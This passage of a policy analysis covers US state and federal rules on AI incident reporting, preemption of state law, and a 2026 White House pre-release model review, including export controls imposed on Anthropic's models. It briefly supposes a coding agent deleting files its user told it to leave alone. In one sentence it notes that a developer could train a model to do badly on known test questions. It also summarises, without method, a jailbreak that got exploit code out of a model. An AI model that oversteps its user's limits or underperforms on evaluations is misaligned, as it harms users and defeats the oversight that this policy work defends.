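The third row probably explains why California's reporting rules did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The fifth row follows from the compute thresholds. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but do not require it.

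A broad definition can cover harmless mistakes. The FRONTIER Act's wording covers any unauthorised access to weights, which could include an employee who briefly opens the wrong folder. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control". If a coding agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone, a cautious lawyer might report it and another might not. So even a duty with a deadline in hours can depend on a phrase as vague as "reasonable care". The definition for stolen weights is fairly simple to fix. A law could require a report whenever someone outside the company obtains a copy or an insider takes one without permission, and exempt harmless mistakes.

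New York might be able to fix its gap before California does, because its office can use its rule-making power to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A court could object that a rule on thefts that cause no injury rewrites the legislature's definition, but the office could reasonably argue that the rule only adds a separate report. California's emergency office has no similar general power in its reporting section.

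### A theft discovered on a Monday

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a security engineer at a large developer finds that someone copied the weights of the company's newest model over the weekend. The developer has signed the EU code and offers the model in all three states. No one is known to have been hurt.

A week later, the police call. The thieves have used the model to break into a factory's control system, and a machine has crushed a worker's hand.

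| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | The developer discovers the theft. The EU's five days begin. No state duty applies. |
| Saturday 6 March | First report to the AI Office |
| Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. | The developer learns of the injury. The state periods begin. |
| Tuesday 9 March, 9 a.m. | Warning to a suitable authority, if another serious injury is imminent |
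| Thursday 11 March, 9 a.m. | Reports to New York's office and to both Illinois recipients |
| Tuesday 23 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services; report on the injury to the AI Office |
| Saturday 3 April | Update to the AI Office, if the theft is still unresolved and the first report went in on 6 March |

The EU code also requires a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If the developer had known of the injury on the first Monday, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due on Thursday 4 March and California's on Tuesday 16 March. A careful developer might aim for 16 March anyway, in case a court decided that it "discovered" the incident when it discovered the theft.

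California would be among the last to receive a report, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its officials might hear earlier from New York, whose office can pass reports to other government bodies but isn't required to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have had a report by 9 a.m. on 4 March, four days before the police called.

The simplest policy for a company is to combine the strictest parts of each law by treating any theft as reportable and telling every authority within 72 hours. The initial reports would not take much work. One short statement would satisfy all three states, while the EU's first report must also cover the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role and the developer's response. Answering follow-up questions from several authorities would take more work, and it would fall to the same few engineers who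 are trying to find out how the thieves got in. A company may also hesitate to file a report that no law requires. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but an early account that turns out to be wrong could still hurt the company in a later lawsuit.

### Accepting a federal rule in place of the state's

Each of the three state laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster describe the same basic procedure in all three:

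1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. The federal text doesn't have to require reports to the state.
2. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. As long as it does so, the state treats it as complying with the matching state duty. If it breaks the federal standard, it breaks state law.

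The third step can subject a developer to stricter requirements. Suppose California accepts a federal standard with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and a developer that chose that standard reports an incident on the fifth day. The developer has broken California law, while a competitor following the state's own rule would still have had ten days to report. A developer might still choose the federal standard because its staff would have only one procedure to learn, and it can withdraw its declaration later.

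Because guidance documents can qualify, the states don't have to wait for Congress. A federal agency could publish voluntary guidance on reporting, and California could accept it. The guidance would stay voluntary, but a developer that declared it would follow the guidance could face a state penalty if it didn't.

New York keeps more oversight than the others. Its developers would have to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. This adds almost no work for the company and lets state officials learn about incidents directly, which could matter in an emergency, when a state may need to warn its own hospitals or power companies.

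Illinois's clause is broader than the other two because it covers safety frameworks and independent audits as well as incident reports. But the federal text must meet four conditions together, including requiring independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. A federal rule that covered only incident reporting could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. Illinois would do better to judge each duty separately, so that a good federal reporting rule could replace the state's before there is a federal audit requirement.

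Equivalence could also work between American and EU law. A separate bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as complying with one of the bill's duties if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. This could save work for the American developers that have already signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The drawback is that EU decisions would then shape what counts as compliance in Illinois.

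All these clauses depend on officials agreeing that two rules are similar enough, and Morrison Foerster notes that the clauses leave state officials broad discretion. A fourth state could also still pass a law with different definitions and no equivalence clause.

### Two proposals to displace state law

Congress could go further through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Preemption can be express, when Congress writes it into the statute, or implied, when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one or that Congress meant to leave no room for state rules. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses may make implied preemption less likely, because a state that accepts compliance with federal rules is harder to accuse of obstructing them. The clauses would not protect state laws from express preemption.

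Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed two clauses that would expressly displace state laws. The first was in their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, it would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The second, in the FRONTIER Act, is narrower but has no end date.

| | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
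|---|---|---|
| What states could no longer regulate | The development of AI models | Developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reporting |
| What they could still regulate | Use and deployment | Use and deployment, protection of minors, the state's own use of AI, and anything covered by general laws |
| Duration | Three years | Permanent |
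| Role of state attorneys general | Enforce the federal standards | Receive reports if they opt in, and sue under the federal law |

The change in scope matters for laws that have little to do with catastrophes. According to a document from Trahan's office, the June draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the Act covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

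Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose the power to write these rules, but a state attorney general could ask a court for fines and an injunction against a developer. The US Attorney General could intervene, and a federal case over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

The July text's ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would normally apply from the day the bill became law. From then on, California could no longer enforce the framework duty it has had since January 2026. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. About 24 models would come out in that year at the rate assumed earlier.

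The word "new" might prevent this. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. But Trahan's office has named the three state laws as the kind the clause targets, so developers would argue the opposite. A court would have to decide, and until then it would be unclear which incident-reporting rules applied.

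The ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties that replace the state laws cover only developers of models above the compute threshold. A developer that trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duty to report the theft of its weights, and no state could impose one. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to close this gap.

Congress could easily fix both faults by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal duty begins, and by displacing state rules only for developers that the federal law covers.

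### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a national rule point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If Illinois requires an audit, a developer in San Francisco has to pay for it, even though Californians can't vote for Illinois legislators. A national regulator could also combine incident reports with intelligence about foreign hackers, which state emergency agencies rarely see. Obernolte wants "a clear federal framework", and Trahan's office argued in its document that transparency and auditing standards "can be better implemented at the federal level". The Trump administration also wants federal law to override state laws, and OpenAI supports federal legislation.

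Illinois accepts part of this argument within its own borders. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's act overrides local AI regulation, so Chicago can't write its own rules for frontier models.

Defenders of state laws reply that Congress may pass nothing, or pass a weak law and leave it unchanged for years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that state legislators had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois told the Daily Herald that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had been unwilling to, and he blamed special interests.

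Carson's and Pritzker's positions are compatible with a federal law, and Carson's organisation has published a detailed plan for one. Much of the disagreement is about whether that law should be a floor, which lets states add duties, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If the federal deadline for a report were 72 hours, New York could require one within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling, even if many incidents showed that 72 hours was too long.

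The states have already been useful for testing legal wording. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline follows New York and Illinois, and its annual audit closely resembles the Illinois one. Its registration form requires the same details as theirs, including a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. If Congress had displaced state laws in 2025, it would have had fewer examples to work from.

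The states have so far tested very little in practice. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties haven't started, and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. States that copy each other's laws also copy the mistakes, and all three states' laws have the same gap for stolen weights. The proposal to close it came from a federal bill.

There is a good case for a single national rule on incident reporting, because officials need to hear about a theft quickly and nobody benefits from four versions of the same form. The federal definition is also better than the states' definitions in the most important situation. But saving developers a few forms is a weak reason to forbid stricter state rules. Congress could get most of the benefit by setting minimum federal requirements, creating one reporting system that can send copies to every state attorney general,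 and making states accept a federal report wherever their own rules require the same information.

A federal ceiling is easier to defend for audits, because two states could require different methods and make a developer pay for both. Even for audits, a time limit like the one in the June draft would be safer than permanent preemption. Developers would know which rules applied for three years, and Congress would have to show that the federal audits worked before extending the preemption.

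## Government review without published criteria: the United States in 2026

While Congress argued over which rules should apply nationwide, the White House began reviewing frontier models before release without a new statute. These reviews can adapt faster than the laws described so far, because officials can ask for something different with each model. But most developers can't read the criteria, and even a developer that takes part may not know what result would satisfy the government.

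### From a voluntary order to export controls

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. According to TechTarget, the draft would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

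The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days.

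Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order did not change agencies' existing legal powers, which included export controls.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

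At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

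The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but outsiders with a copy could check the company's claim by giving the other models the same tasks.

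Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

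OpenAI had meanwhile faced a milder form of the same problem. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

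### What a developer could know beforehand

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. White House staff went over it with invited companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Everyone else has had to rely on the June order and on leaks, most of them reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

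| Question | The published order | Leaks about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Which tests apply? | A classified benchmark, with results shared "as appropriate" | Officials from several agencies take part in the review |
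| What result is good enough? | Not stated | Not reported |
| How long does the review take? | Up to 30 days of access | 30 days, with models as close to release as possible |
| How can a developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Not reported |

A developer in the process can ask whether its model is covered, but it will have more trouble finding out what result is good enough. The events of June don't clarify this much. Anthropic tested with the government for weeks before launch and was still subject to the directive. By the time the controls ended, the company had a new classifier, but it had also offered the government earlier access to models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant" share of computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work. Another developer can't tell which of them mattered, or whether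 officials will expect the same from it.

The order limits the government's access before a planned release to 30 days, but it doesn't specify what happens if officials are still worried on day 31. If a company submitted an early version, the government could test it while the company finished its own work. A near-final version would give officials a better idea of what the public will get, but it would be more likely to delay the launch. The number of models shouldn't cause long queues. At the 24 releases a year assumed earlier, a 30-day review of every model would mean about two under review at any time (24 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2).

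The order provides little basis for an appeal. Just Security argued in June that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. This claim is hard to test when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, or complies and negotiates, as Anthropic did. The main export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies.

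Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first sent 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request.

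On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials considered no part of them releasable. They withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption is an odd one to apply to a finished text that officials had already reviewed with several companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

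### Whether the framework is really voluntary

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner argues more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licence, but the export controls showed every developer what might happen if it ignored a request. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, before the framework existed.

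Conner also considers the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. That seems too strong as a matter of law, since the order only denies that its own section creates a licence and expressly preserves other powers. The argument is more convincing as a description of the pressure on companies. Launching before a review can be risky, even though Anthropic's 19-day shutdown was shorter than a full 30-day review. Nobody knew on 12 June how long the shutdown would last, and Anthropic had to cut off customers who were already using the models. Calfee and Craswell's work on uncertain penalties suggests that companies in that position would be cautious.

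The system still lacks one advantage of real licensing, mandatory participation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't need. So the system can impose some of the burdens of a licence on a few American companies while a comparable open model is not reviewed.

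### The case for secrecy and discretion

The government's best argument is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's launch, which no legislature could have done. If Amazon's technique had opened up the model's full ability to attack computer systems, attackers would have had a month to use it while the government collected comments on a proposed rule.

There are also good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published list of the cyber abilities that most worry the NSA would help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do badly on known questions. Companies want officials to protect unreleased models and trade secrets. According to the leaks, the framework limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who has access.

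Officials may also need to judge each model separately because the science of AI testing is so young. A columnist for Semafor criticised the secrecy but suspected that the government had little to hide yet, comparing AI testing with aviation in the 1920s. A threshold published too early might be wrong, and companies would build their plans around it. This is consistent with developers' own frameworks, in which measurable risk thresholds are among the weakest parts.

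These arguments justify hiding test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not who decides, how long a decision may take, what reasons a company will get or how it can object. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell learners which mistakes will fail them. The government can date criteria that are likely to change and mark them as provisional.

Anthropic's own proposal shows what a published criterion might look like. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would score each one on four points:

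- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. A technique that let beginners shut down power grids with one prompt would score high on at least three points. Officials could publish such a scale, and the score at which they would normally act, without revealing how any jailbreak works. But they shouldn't simply adopt the companies' version, because developers would then set the limit on their own products.

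### Favouritism and lost experience

Critics worry most about unequal treatment. Companies that White House staff did not invite can't prepare for a review they may face next year, and invited companies can't compare their cases. Anthropic's model was unavailable to everyone for 19 days, while OpenAI could serve selected partners and got approval for a broad launch after 12. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since Anthropic's model was already on the market and had a reported flaw, but outsiders can't check because the reasons weren't published.

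Secrecy also makes political pressure harder to detect. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But officials could use the same discretion to punish a critic, help a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. No source shows that officials have done any of these things. Publishing its reasons would also benefit the government, because outsiders cannot currently tell an honest decision against Anthropic from a vindictive one.

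The most lasting harm may be the lack of a public record. Published decisions can gradually show other developers what a vague duty requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published more than 40 model evaluations before officials told it in June to stop while they implemented the order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Congress now has less evidence about which tests work as it decides whether to require testing by law.

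Few of these critics want the government to stop reviewing models. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in statute. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes an attempt to define such a process.

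### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under Section 8 of the bill's July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The procedure would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
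2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It can apply to part of a model's use, such as one group of users or one means of access. Congress gets a copy within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
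4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which must handle the case as fast as possible. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

The developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary has to lift the order once its stated conditions are met.

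| | Directive of 12 June 2026 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National security | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons given | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding |
| Time limit | None that Anthropic reported | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Way to end it | Negotiation | Stated conditions, or a hearing |
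| Publication | The company announced it | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions |

The bill preserves most of Commerce's ability to act quickly, because a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It would also have helped Anthropic in June, because the company would have known from the start the alleged danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Commerce might also have found a narrower restriction. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, Commerce would have struggled to show an imminent catastrophe.

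However, a provisional order could have covered the whole 19-day shutdown. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, and courts can't review them before a final order unless the challenge is that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day must get a decision by day 30, and without a final order the suspension would end by day 37. That is a long delay when competitors release models every few weeks. ARI's 72-hour limit, which only a court could extend, protects developers better. A compromise would let a judge review a provisional order in a closed hearing after ten days.

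The rule on technical evidence also gives the Secretary the wrong incentive. Before making a written finding, the Secretary must assess the model using any relevant methods the department has published. If it has published none, the Secretary does not have to assess the model, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason to keep the methods secret. The bill could instead require the department to publish its general methods within a year and keep only the test questions confidential.

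The bill's largest gap is in how it treats other federal powers. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. But Commerce could still use export controls, with fewer limits, by citing a smaller danger, such as foreign rivals getting a useful cyber tool. Conner wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". The bill could achieve this by applying the same duties to export controls on models. It would also need to cover informal requests, since after June 2026 a developer may comply without waiting for an order.
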